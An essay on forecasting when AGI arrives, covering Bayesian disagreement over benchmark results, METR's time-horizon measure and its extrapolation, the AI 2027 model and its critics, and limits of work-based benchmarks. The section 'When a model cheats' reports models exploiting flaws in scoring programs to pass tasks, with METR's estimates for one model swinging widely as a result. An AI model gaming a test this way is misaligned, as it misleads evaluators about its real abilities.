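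The starting chance of 1 in 300 is the weakest part of the method. Davidson bases it on comparisons with other projects, including 11 ambitious technologies that scientific fields set out to build, which took a median of 75 years. He calls these arguments fairly weak and favours a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The result also depends on what he counts as an attempt. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 is 4 percent if he counts years, 8 percent if he counts growth in research effort, and 15 percent if he counts growth in the computing power used for the largest AI systems. The last two figures are higher because research and computing were growing fast, so each year contains more attempts. His overall estimate was 8 percent, and other plausible choices gave between 1 and 18 percent.

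All these figures leave out most of what people argue about. Davidson imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only yearly reports on the amount of AI research and computing power, and the news that AGI has not arrived, so has never seen a benchmark score. The method excludes all evidence about how close AI is to AGI and how fast it is getting closer. Davidson accepts that for some people this is the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought leaving it out made AGI look too likely in the next few years, because the systems of the time were so far from it. With today's systems, leaving it out may well make AGI look too unlikely.

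The estimate is most useful as a starting point for adding other evidence. If someone begins at 8 percent and sees six independent passes, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, their forecast rises to 50 percent. If all six passes have one shared cause, it rises to less than 12 percent. Two people could share Davidson's starting point, see the same six results, and end up almost 40 points apart because they disagree about whether the passes are independent.

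### How one result can drive two people apart

People can also disagree about what a single pass means. Suppose a believer puts the chance that AGI is near at 50 percent, and the chance that a system passes some test at 90 percent if AGI is near and 30 percent if it is not. A sceptic puts the chance that AGI is near at 10 percent, and the chance of a pass at 90 percent either way. When a system passes, the believer moves to 75 percent and the sceptic stays at 10. The gap between them grows from 40 points to 65, although both have applied Bayes' rule correctly to the same result.

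Different starting points alone would not keep their forecasts apart for long. The table shows both forecasts over several independent passes, along with that of an open-minded sceptic who also starts at 10 percent but accepts the believer's likelihood ratio.

| Passes | Believer | Open-minded sceptic | Sceptic who expects passes either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 10% |
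| 2 | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 96% | 10% |

The open-minded sceptic falls slightly further behind after the first pass, in percentage points, but almost agrees with the believer after five.

The sceptic who expects a pass whether AGI is near or far gives a failure the same probability, 0.1, in both cases, so a failure cannot count as evidence that AGI is far away. Anyone who does treat failures on a test as evidence that AGI is far away has to treat passes as at least some evidence that it is near. The believer's forecast depends more on the result, since a failure would have cut it from 50 to 12.5 percent.

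Jern and colleagues explain how reasonable people can reach different likelihood ratios. In one example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that White is ahead. Alice thinks Smith is playing White and concludes that Smith is the better player, while Bob thinks Smith is playing Black and concludes that Jones is better. Jern and colleagues prove that when a result depends only on the hypothesis in question, people who agree on the likelihoods must revise their beliefs in the same direction. When the result also depends on something else they disagree about, they can revise them in opposite directions.

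For benchmarks, the obvious additional factor is whether the developer trained the system on material like the test. Suppose the believer and the sceptic both accept these probabilities of a pass:

| | Trained for the test | Not trained for the test |
|---|---|---|
| AGI near | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| AGI not near | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If the believer thinks there is a 25 percent chance of such training, the probability of a pass when AGI is not near is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 0.3, and the likelihood ratio is 3. If the sceptic is certain that such training took place, the ratio is 1. They then disagree about what the pass means only because they disagree about one fact, how the developer trained the system. A pass could even lower someone's estimate of the chance that AGI is near. A person who thinks that companies pursue test scores and neglect the new ideas AGI needs might consider a pass less likely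 if AGI is near than if it is not.

Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, tested whether people move apart when Bayes' rule implies they should. They repeated an experiment by Jern and colleagues with 314 American adults. Participants read about a patient who had one of four made-up diseases, which belonged to two types. They also saw a chart of how common each disease was, which favoured one type for half of the participants and the other type for the rest. They then saw two conflicting results from a test that was right 70 percent of the time. In one condition, the researchers chose results that should have raised each group's confidence in its original view from 65 to 83 percent.

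In that condition, 45 percent of participants became more confident, compared with 31 percent in a control condition where the results favoured neither type. But the average size of the change was about the same in both conditions, so participants' views diverged less than those of ideal reasoners would have. The result makes it harder to assume that Bayes' rule explains real disagreements, although a short task about fictional diseases is very different from a dispute in which people have reputations at stake.

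Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that the standard assumptions of Bayesian reasoning rule out predictable polarisation, whatever background beliefs people hold. If a sceptic expects next year's results to make her more sceptical, conservation of expected evidence requires her to be more sceptical already. Under these assumptions, a person who always knows in advance which way new results will push them is updating in a biased way. Dorst himself argues that predictable polarisation can be rational, but he has to reject the standard assumptions to do so.

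### The theorems on agreement and their conditions

Several theorems seem to imply that disagreements like this cannot last. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Aumann proved that if two people have the same priors and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. Having the same priors means they would believe the same thing given the same information (Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted on Econlib). Common knowledge means each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

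An example adapted from Aumann shows that two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. A fair four-sided die lands on 1, and Ann and Ben each estimate the chance that it shows a 1 or a 4. Ann is told only whether the number is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Ben is told only whether it is a 4. Each knows what kind of information the other gets. Ann learns that the number is low, so her answer is one half. Ben learns that it is not a 4, so his answer is one third. Each can work out the other's answer, but Ben does not know that Ann knows his. As far as he can tell, the die might show a 3, in which case Ann could not rule out a 4 and so would not know his answer.

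The difference disappears once they talk. Ben says "one third", so Ann knows the number is not a 4. If it were a 3, she would now know that and change her answer to zero. Instead she repeats "one half". Ben infers that the number is 1 or 2 and changes his own answer to one half. They have passed on their evidence by stating their probabilities in turn, without describing the evidence itself.

A single number usually conveys much less. In another of Aumann's examples, two people toss the same coin separately, and neither knows how many times the other has tossed it. An estimate of two thirds for heads could come from one toss that landed heads, or from three heads and a tail. The listener cannot tell which, and so does not know how much weight to give the estimate. Someone who hears only a median date for AGI has the same problem.

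AGI forecasters do not meet Aumann's conditions. They can read many of the same published results, so much of their disagreement comes from how they interpret those results, which in Aumann's framework is a difference in priors. The economist John Harsanyi held that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann replied that his theorem might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree, but he did not think this conclusive because each may suspect the other of systematic bias. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four further assumptions that Aumann used without stating them in the theorem, including common knowledge that both people update by the standard rule. Few people would assume that the head of an AI company, or a professional critic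 of one, updates that way. Even Kokotajlo and Lifland, who share a model and data and so come closer to Aumann's conditions than most forecasters, gave different dates.

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about two people who start with different beliefs about a process and watch the same stream of data forever. As QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains, the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event will shrink to zero, provided neither began by giving zero probability to something the other considered possible. A sceptic who is absolutely certain that developers train for every test would violate this condition, because a long run of results could then look impossible to the sceptic and possible to the believer. A sceptic who is 95 percent certain could still meet it.

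The theorem gives no deadline by which two people's forecasts must converge, and only a limited number of new benchmarks will appear before 2035. It also covers only forecasts of the data, so a believer and a sceptic could come to expect exactly the same benchmark scores next year and still disagree about whether a system with those scores is close to AGI. If everyone accepted some visible sign that AGI had arrived, the date of that sign would be part of the data and the theorem would cover it. Nobody has proposed a sign that everyone accepts, and even with one, the two might agree on the date only after the sign had appeared.

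Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that people can keep disagreeing when they are unsure what the data mean. In their model, two people watch an endless series of public signals to learn which of two possible states the world is in. In the standard theory, both know how often each signal occurs in each state, and they end up agreeing. Acemoglu and colleagues instead give each person a small doubt about those frequencies.

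One of their examples can be restated in terms of AI tests. The believer starts with a two-thirds chance that AGI is near, and the sceptic with one third. The believer is almost certain that AI will pass 80 percent of new tests if AGI is near and 20 percent if it is not. The sceptic is almost certain that the figures are 70 and 30. Both allow a tiny chance that passes have nothing to do with AGI, in which case any pass rate is possible. Over a huge number of tests, AI passes 80 percent. The believer becomes nearly certain that AGI is near. The result fits neither of the sceptic's predictions, so the sceptic decides that the tests are uninformative and stays at one third. If the rate had been 70 percent, the sceptic would have become nearly certain and the believer would have stayed at two thirds. Whatever the rate, they end up at least 33 points apart, even though each was almost sure at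 the start of being the only one who would learn the truth.

The example is extreme, since few people who expected 70 percent would dismiss 80 percent as meaningless. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that small doubts do not always prevent agreement. In one family of cases, agreement survives if the probability of unexpected frequencies falls exponentially or faster with their distance from the expected ones, as in a bell curve, but not if it falls only as a power of that distance. They also show that people with small doubts can agree closely for a long time before their views separate. Since no AGI forecaster will ever see unlimited data, the result is more useful as a warning against relying on eventual agreement than as an explanation of why particular people disagree now.

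Their informal examples are closer to the argument over AGI. In one, a university president hears that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. A few articles in it help a candidate for promotion, but a candidate with 2,000 would make her doubt the journal's reputation. A long series of passes can raise similar doubt about a test, as the success of Cognizant's tiny model did for ARC-AGI-1. Knowing what the signals mean is the condition that most clearly fails for AGI, because people disagree about what a benchmark score implies about general ability.

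### Testing the likelihoods

People can investigate what a pass means, so their likelihood ratios need not stay different. Suppose the sceptic is 95 percent sure, rather than certain, that the developer trained its system for the test. With the pass probabilities in the table above, a pass moves the sceptic from 10 percent to only 10.4. Researchers then examine the training data, try the system on new tasks of the same kind, and establish that the developer did not train it for the test. The likelihood ratio is now 9 for both people, so the sceptic goes to 50 percent and the believer to 90. A second, independent pass of the same kind would take them to 90 and 99 percent. If the researchers had found such training, the two would have returned to 10 and 50 percent, still apart but agreeing that the pass was not evidence either way. A sceptic who began certain of such training could not move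 at all, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero.

In practice the findings are rarely so clear. For example, comparing Claude Opus 5's scores on ARC-AGI-3 and Witness did not show whether Anthropic had trained the model on similar games.

Forecasters can also be judged on how well they predict test results. Before the result in the original example, the believer gave a pass a 60 percent chance overall (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3), while the sceptic gave it 90 percent. The sceptic therefore better predicted the result that the believer takes as a sign of AGI, and an onlooker who had trusted both equally should now favour the sceptic's view of the test by 1.5 to 1. But the sceptic deserves this credit only if they predicted the pass in advance. Someone who expected the test to go unpassed for years cannot fairly say afterwards that a pass was likely in any case. If Todd is right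 that most forecasters expected too little progress, many sceptics may be in this position.

*Convergence of opinions* (Vovk, 2023) states this idea mathematically. Vovk considers two forecasters who at every step issue probabilities for the whole future, and proves that either their forecasts converge or at least one forecaster is discredited. He counts a forecaster as discredited, roughly speaking, if someone with limited funds could have become rich without limit by betting against the forecasts. Like Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, this one concerns endless data. A record on benchmarks could therefore count against someone's view of benchmarks long before it settled anything about AGI.

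History helps estimate only one half of the likelihood ratio, the chance that a system passes a test when AGI is not near. Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and AGI did not follow within 25 years, so a computer could evidently play chess better than the world champion while AGI was still far off. Other tests that AI passed decades ago provide the same kind of evidence. There is no such record for the years just before AGI, because nobody can yet show that those years have begun. Estimates of how likely a pass is when AGI is near therefore have to come from theories of what general intelligence requires, and Amodei and LeCun, for example, start from very different ones.

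## How a trend in test scores is turned into a date

To get a date from test scores, even people who agree on what a passed test means need a measure that has risen at a steady rate, and a level on it that stands for AGI or a milestone on the way. Percentage scores are a poor choice because they stop at 100. METR instead uses a time horizon, which has no upper limit. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Many of the best-known forecasts, including those of the AI Futures Project, extend the trend in time horizons.

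### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. Researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks themselves.

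Each model attempted every task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues then fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log h − log t)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, and *h* and β are the values that best fit the model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50 percent, so *h* is the model's 50 percent time horizon. β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The formula resembles the one behind Epoch AI's index, except that it uses human time to measure each task's difficulty, while Epoch infers difficulty from the models' scores.

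METR initially estimated GPT-5's 50 percent horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80 percent horizon at 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion thread. A curve through those two points gives GPT-5 a 66 percent chance on a one-hour task and a 26 percent chance on an eight-hour task. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long GPT-5 can work, and AI systems usually finish a task several times faster than people do. GPT-5's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

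The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where every doubling has the same height, and fit a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time, which was 207 days, or about seven months, for models released between 2019 and early 2025. The 95 percent confidence interval was 166 to 240 days.

### The series so far, and where the tasks run out

The GPT-2 figure below comes from Kwa and colleagues, and the Claude Mythos Preview figure comes from METR. The others come from Timothy B. Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

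| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |

GPT-5's horizon is longer here than the one METR first published because METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the new set and got a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series, close to the original figure, but 89 days for models released since 2024. Other estimates of the recent rate are nearer four months. Estimates by a single person also vary with the period. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that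 year, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically.

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Its set contained only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so METR's confidence interval for it runs from 5 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours made with this set are unreliable.

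In November 2026, METR published results from a new set of tasks, including some that are much longer and more open-ended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes abilities that matter for AI research and are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. The longer tasks let METR extend the series, mainly for work that a computer can check.

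### The arithmetic

Getting from a horizon to a date takes one formula:

waiting time = doubling time × log2(target horizon / present horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the present horizon and the target. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A work-month is 167 hours, about 14 times as long, which is 3.8 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the horizon reaches a work-month about 15 months later, in May 2027.

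| Target | Doublings | At 89 days each | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 3.8 | 11 months (January 2027) | 15 months (May 2027) | 27 months (May 2028) |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | 22 months (December 2027) | 30 months (August 2028) | 52 months (June 2030) |

All six dates start from the same measurement, but they differ by up to three and a half years. The forecaster chooses the target and the years used to fit the trend, and those years determine the doubling time. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues used the same calculation to estimate that the horizon would reach one work-month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The dates in the top row, calculated about a year later, are all before mid-2028 because the horizon had grown faster than the long-run trend.

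METR's data do not show which target, if any, corresponds to AGI. In *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, Second Thoughts complained in 2025 that many readers thought the original paper confirmed AGI within five years, when it had forecast only the length of software tasks AI could complete. A system that can complete month-long programming tasks half the time might still be unable to do most other jobs.

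### Errors in the level and errors in the rate

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative sample of people, drawn from its staff's peers. The effect on a forecast date depends on the kind of error this causes. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor too, but the doubling time does not change, so the date moves by the same number of months whatever the target horizon.

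Results from Kwa and colleagues allow an estimate of such a shift. On METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code. If METR measured all its tasks in maintainers' hours, and the same ratio held, horizons would shrink by 2.3 to 4.2 doublings. At four months per doubling, that would push the projected date for any target back by 9 to 17 months.

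ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain. A consistent error in the human times as large as the differences between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is about five months of progress at a four-month doubling time. Whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people remains untested. If it did, those tasks look shorter than they should, and horizons have been growing faster than the chart shows.

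Other tests also agree more on how fast time horizons grow than on how long they are. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies a similar method to a different set of machine learning tasks and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, but gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 38 hours, three times METR's figure. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends but very different horizons in areas including self-driving and operating a computer.

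That difference matters a great deal for AGI, which has to cover far more than software. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Suppose that in some field the horizon in February 2026 was a thousand times shorter than in software, or about 43 seconds. It would need almost 14 doublings to reach a work-month, which would take four and a half years if each doubling took four months and eight years if each took seven. The slower rate may be the safer assumption for such fields. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models by trial and error because computers can check the answers. It warns that the speed-up may not extend to other work.

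### Which success rate to require

An AI system that fails half the time can still be very useful if someone can easily check its work and run it again. It is much less useful where mistakes are serious or hard to notice. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons and grew at about the same rate. A factor of five is 2.3 doublings, so if horizons double every four months, requiring 80 percent reliability instead of 50 percent delays any target by about nine months.

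Part of the gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons may come from the choice of curve. In METR's fit, a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80 percent horizon and raises the 50 percent one. METR estimates that other reasonable curves would cut the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent and raise their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. If both changes applied in full, a fivefold gap would shrink to a factor of about 1.6.

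Many jobs require a success rate far above 80 percent. METR does not report a 99 percent time horizon because measuring one would require many more short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

### Whether the curve bends

A constant doubling time is an assumption. If every doubling takes four months, AI with a 12-hour horizon reaches a work-year in about 30 months. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10 percent less time than the last, it gets there in about 22 months. If each takes 10 percent longer, it needs about 41. Measurement error would easily hide the difference between these curves over the first two or three doublings.

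METR uses an exponential because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a definite date. METR does not fit an S-shaped curve, which would level off, because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but the resemblance also means that smooth growth so far cannot rule one out.

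Horizon length may not measure difficulty on an even scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a human needs makes a task harder by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

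The easy stretch does not explain the recent acceleration, because the best models crossed it earlier, between GPT-4 and o1, when doublings took about six months. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.6 they were mostly past it, and doublings took less than three and a half months. If Fithian is right, the chart overstates progress in the earlier period and therefore understates the acceleration that followed.

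Whether progress is still accelerating depends partly on which models one counts. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate. That interpretation is hard to defend after adding the models that Anthropic has kept for internal use. METR's November report on Anthropic included these internal results in its evidence.

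The cause of the acceleration matters more for a long forecast than its exact size. If AI is speeding up AI research, each improvement helps bring the next one sooner, and the curve should keep bending upward. If the cause is money, the curve should straighten when spending stops growing so fast. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and ruled out extra computing power as the explanation. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's guess that AI was the main cause. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis finds that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot determine the cause while the main evidence stays secret.

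### When a model cheats

Sometimes a model gets a good score without doing the task, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR searches for such runs with software and language models, and human reviewers then decide how to score them. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it estimated the model's 50 percent horizon at 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how it treated the suspected cheating.

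The horizon is lowest if a run with suspected cheating counts as a failure, highest if it counts as a success, and in between if it is left out. Counting it as a failure is defensible because the model did not do what it was asked. But the model might have been able to do the task without cheating, so the lower figure may understate its ability. METR did not consider any of the figures robust.

The lowest and highest estimates are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or 18 months at a four-month doubling time. AI had already passed a work-month in June 2026 by the highest estimate, but would not do so until about October 2027 by the lowest.

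### The AI 2027 timelines model

The AI Futures Project published its *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025, along with a model to forecast when AI companies would have a "superhuman coder". A superhuman coder is an AI that does the work of the companies' best programmers, but faster, and cheaply enough to run in many copies. The model estimated the date in two ways.

One method, which the group called time horizon extension, used the formula above with ranges instead of single values. The forecasters gave ranges for the present horizon, the doubling time and the horizon a superhuman coder would need, and allowed for AI speeding up research along the way. A computer drew values from these ranges many times and calculated a date from each set, which produced a distribution of dates instead of a single year.

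The other method, "benchmarks and gaps", started from RE-Bench, a group of seven machine learning research tasks that METR also uses. The forecasters estimated when AI would saturate it, and then how long AI would need to close the remaining gaps between RE-Bench and the real job. For instance, real projects last longer, involve more code, and rarely provide a score to aim at. Unlike a single trend line, this method explicitly accounts for these differences. But only its starting point came from test scores, and the sizes of the gaps were largely the forecasters' own estimates.

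In many of the simulations, the horizon grew faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, then 3.65, and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever it was at the start.

The writer titotal attacked this assumption in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). One of titotal's main objections was that the forecast date hardly depends on AI's measured present horizon. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and later ones are shorter, AI that starts with a 15-minute horizon reaches a work-year in about 34 months, and AI that starts at 15 seconds reaches it in about 39. With a constant doubling time, the lower start would add more than two years.

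Titotal also argued that the curve fits past data poorly. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about an hour for the best models of early 2025, almost 11 doublings in six years. Applying the 10 percent rule backwards from a 4.5-month doubling gives about eight years for the same doublings.

Lifland replied that some of the criticisms were correct, and the group revised the model but kept the possibility of faster-than-exponential growth. There is a reasonable argument for that possibility. People can carry on with a project for years, so to match them at tasks of every length, AI would eventually need an unlimited horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. The argument does not show when the curve should start to bend, or that each doubling should take 10 percent less time. People's own horizons may not be unlimited either. In METR's tests, skilled professionals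 succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at tasks from the two harder groups, although some might have succeeded with more time.

Sarma and colleagues list the lack of independent testing of influential models as a weakness of AGI forecasting. Titotal's critique was a rare exception, written by a volunteer after the scenario had become famous.

In December 2025 the group released a new model that put full automation of coding roughly three years later than the original had, mainly because the group expected a smaller boost to research from AI before that point. In the spring of 2026 the group moved its dates earlier again, partly because Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. That removed log2(3), or about 1.6, doublings from the wait, which is a little over six months at his four-month doubling time. METR had no tasks close to either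 length, so nobody could check which was closer to the truth.

### Grading the scenario

The AI Futures Project has also compared events with the scenario's measurable predictions. In its first grading, it found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, so a year of real progress matched about eight months of the scenario. It put the pace at about 75 percent in a later grading and at 70 to 90 percent in the next.

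*AI 2027* predicted a superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If progress runs at 65 percent of the predicted pace, the coder would arrive in about March 2028, and at 75 percent, in about November 2027. A pace of 70 to 90 percent gives a date between mid-2027 and the start of 2028. Predicting progress a quarter or a third too fast is a modest error for such an aggressive forecast, though the group was grading its own forecast and had to combine very different predictions into one number.

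Individual predictions can be hard to grade. In the thread by tdo, commenters pointed out in August 2025 that the scenario predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that month, while the best model had about 75. The prediction missed, but OpenAI's later audit suggests that a model with no memory of the answers would have been unlikely to score above 84. Another commenter noted that a chart published with the scenario showed an 80 percent horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, and doubted that any model would get close that year because GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes. No model was known to have come close by December, but according to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, only months later than the chart predicted.

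The group changed its view again after METR's report on Anthropic in November. According to Mowshowitz, Kokotajlo and Lifland said that if METR was right, the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. A revision that large is much easier to get by changing how fast the curve bends than by slightly changing the present horizon or the target. METR's report was about that rate, the input that titotal had criticised most.

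### Why forecasters still use trend lines

Simple trend lines have a good record against expert judgement. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock compared many years of experts' forecasts about politics and economics with mechanical rules. He found no field in which the experts clearly beat a rule that extended recent trends. A 2022 forecasting tournament suggests the same is true for AI. A trend line includes the combined effect of many causes without anyone having to list them, and it is not affected by discussion of the latest product launch.

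A forecaster could have predicted GPT-5's horizon closely by continuing METR's trend, in which the horizon doubled every seven months, and ignoring arguments that progress was about to jump or was fading. Starting from o3's horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes in April 2025, the trend gives about 2 hours 13 minutes for August, and METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. Some of that precision is luck, given how uncertain each horizon is. Before 2025, Greenblatt had seen fairly strong arguments for a burst of progress that might have taken the horizon to eight hours by August, while others later took GPT-5's disappointing release as a sign that progress was fading.

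The same trend was less accurate over the next six months. Extending it from GPT-5's revised horizon of three hours gives 5.4 hours for February 2026, when METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. The 5.4-hour figure is just inside that estimate's confidence interval, but a forecast of no further progress would have been much further off.

Moore's law is the usual model for this kind of forecast. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares METR's chart to Gordon Moore's prediction that the density of components on a chip would keep doubling, which held up for more than 50 years. But Moore first predicted a doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised that to every two years. Over a decade, the first rate multiplies density by about 1,000 and the second by 32. A date calculated from his first rate would soon have been badly wrong, even though he was right that density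 would keep rising.

Different measures of AI progress have also shown similar trends. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. GPT-6 Astra scored 17 points more than GPT-5 and came out 13 months later, which implies a doubling every 3.8 months. This closely matches the recent METR trend and covers a period that METR's older tasks could not measure. However, the two measures are not independent, because the rule is based on models that had taken both sets of tests, and both consist largely of tasks with checkable answers. Naam thinks such charts greatly overstate what AI can do in real work, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents complete only 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own.

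The trend should be most reliable over two or three doublings on the kind of task METR already uses. A software task that takes a person a month is only slightly beyond that range, and AI would reach it in January 2027 at an 89-day doubling time. Checking this will be slow, because each attempt to time a person on such a task takes a month.

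## What test scores do and do not show about real work

Even if AI completes a month-long software task in early 2027, it may not be able to do a programmer's job for a month. Before a model starts a test task, someone has described the task, gathered the necessary files and decided what counts as success. In a job, the worker does much of this.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) examines three benchmarks that use professional work instead of exam questions. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, consists of projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients. GDPval, from OpenAI, has tasks that experts wrote for 44 occupations. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Brand and Burnham expect rising scores on all three to go with real usefulness,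 but they think even very high scores would not mean that AI could take over whole jobs, because the tasks are too self-contained.

### How a task differs from a job

In all three benchmarks, the model gets one set of instructions and hands in one result. The benchmarks' designers have already decided what is wanted, whereas workers usually have to find that out by going back and forth with a client or manager. Suppose a project takes a person ten hours, four of them spent working out what the client wants. A model that does the other six hours' work perfectly in a few minutes would score 100 percent on the benchmark version. A worker using the model would still need about four hours per project, so could finish only about two and a half times as many projects as before.

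GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also supply everything the model needs and almost nothing else. An office worker has to find the right file among old drafts and know the company's policies. APEX-Agents includes duplicate and irrelevant files on purpose. In February 2026 the best score on it was 30 percent, against 74 percent on GDPval, but its tasks were also made harder for models in other ways, so nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the extra files. Knowing the setting matters a great deal for people too. METR found that outside contractors took far longer to fix its software than its own maintainers did. A model that matches a skilled outsider may still be a poor substitute for someone who knows the code.

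A mistake on a benchmark lowers the score by only a few points. An AI agent that booked travel correctly 95 percent of the time would do well on most tests. But if each correct booking saved a customer $10 worth of time and each wrong one cost $500, then 100 bookings would save $950 and lose $2,500. The same agent could be useful if customers could check each booking quickly before paying.

The test also ends when the model hands in its work. In a company, colleagues then have to review that work, combine it with their own and fix any problems that appear later. The model's score reflects its output but not the time reviewers spend on it, even if the model doubles the amount they have to review.

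Scores can also understate how useful AI is. The Remote Labor Index gives no credit for an animation that is nearly good enough, although it might save a professional days of work. Brand and Burnham also suspect that weak harnesses lowered models' scores on all three benchmarks.

### Tests made from paid work

The Remote Labor Index has 240 projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, according to Epoch AI. Scale AI reports that the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200. Human evaluators compare each AI result with the freelancer's, and the automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

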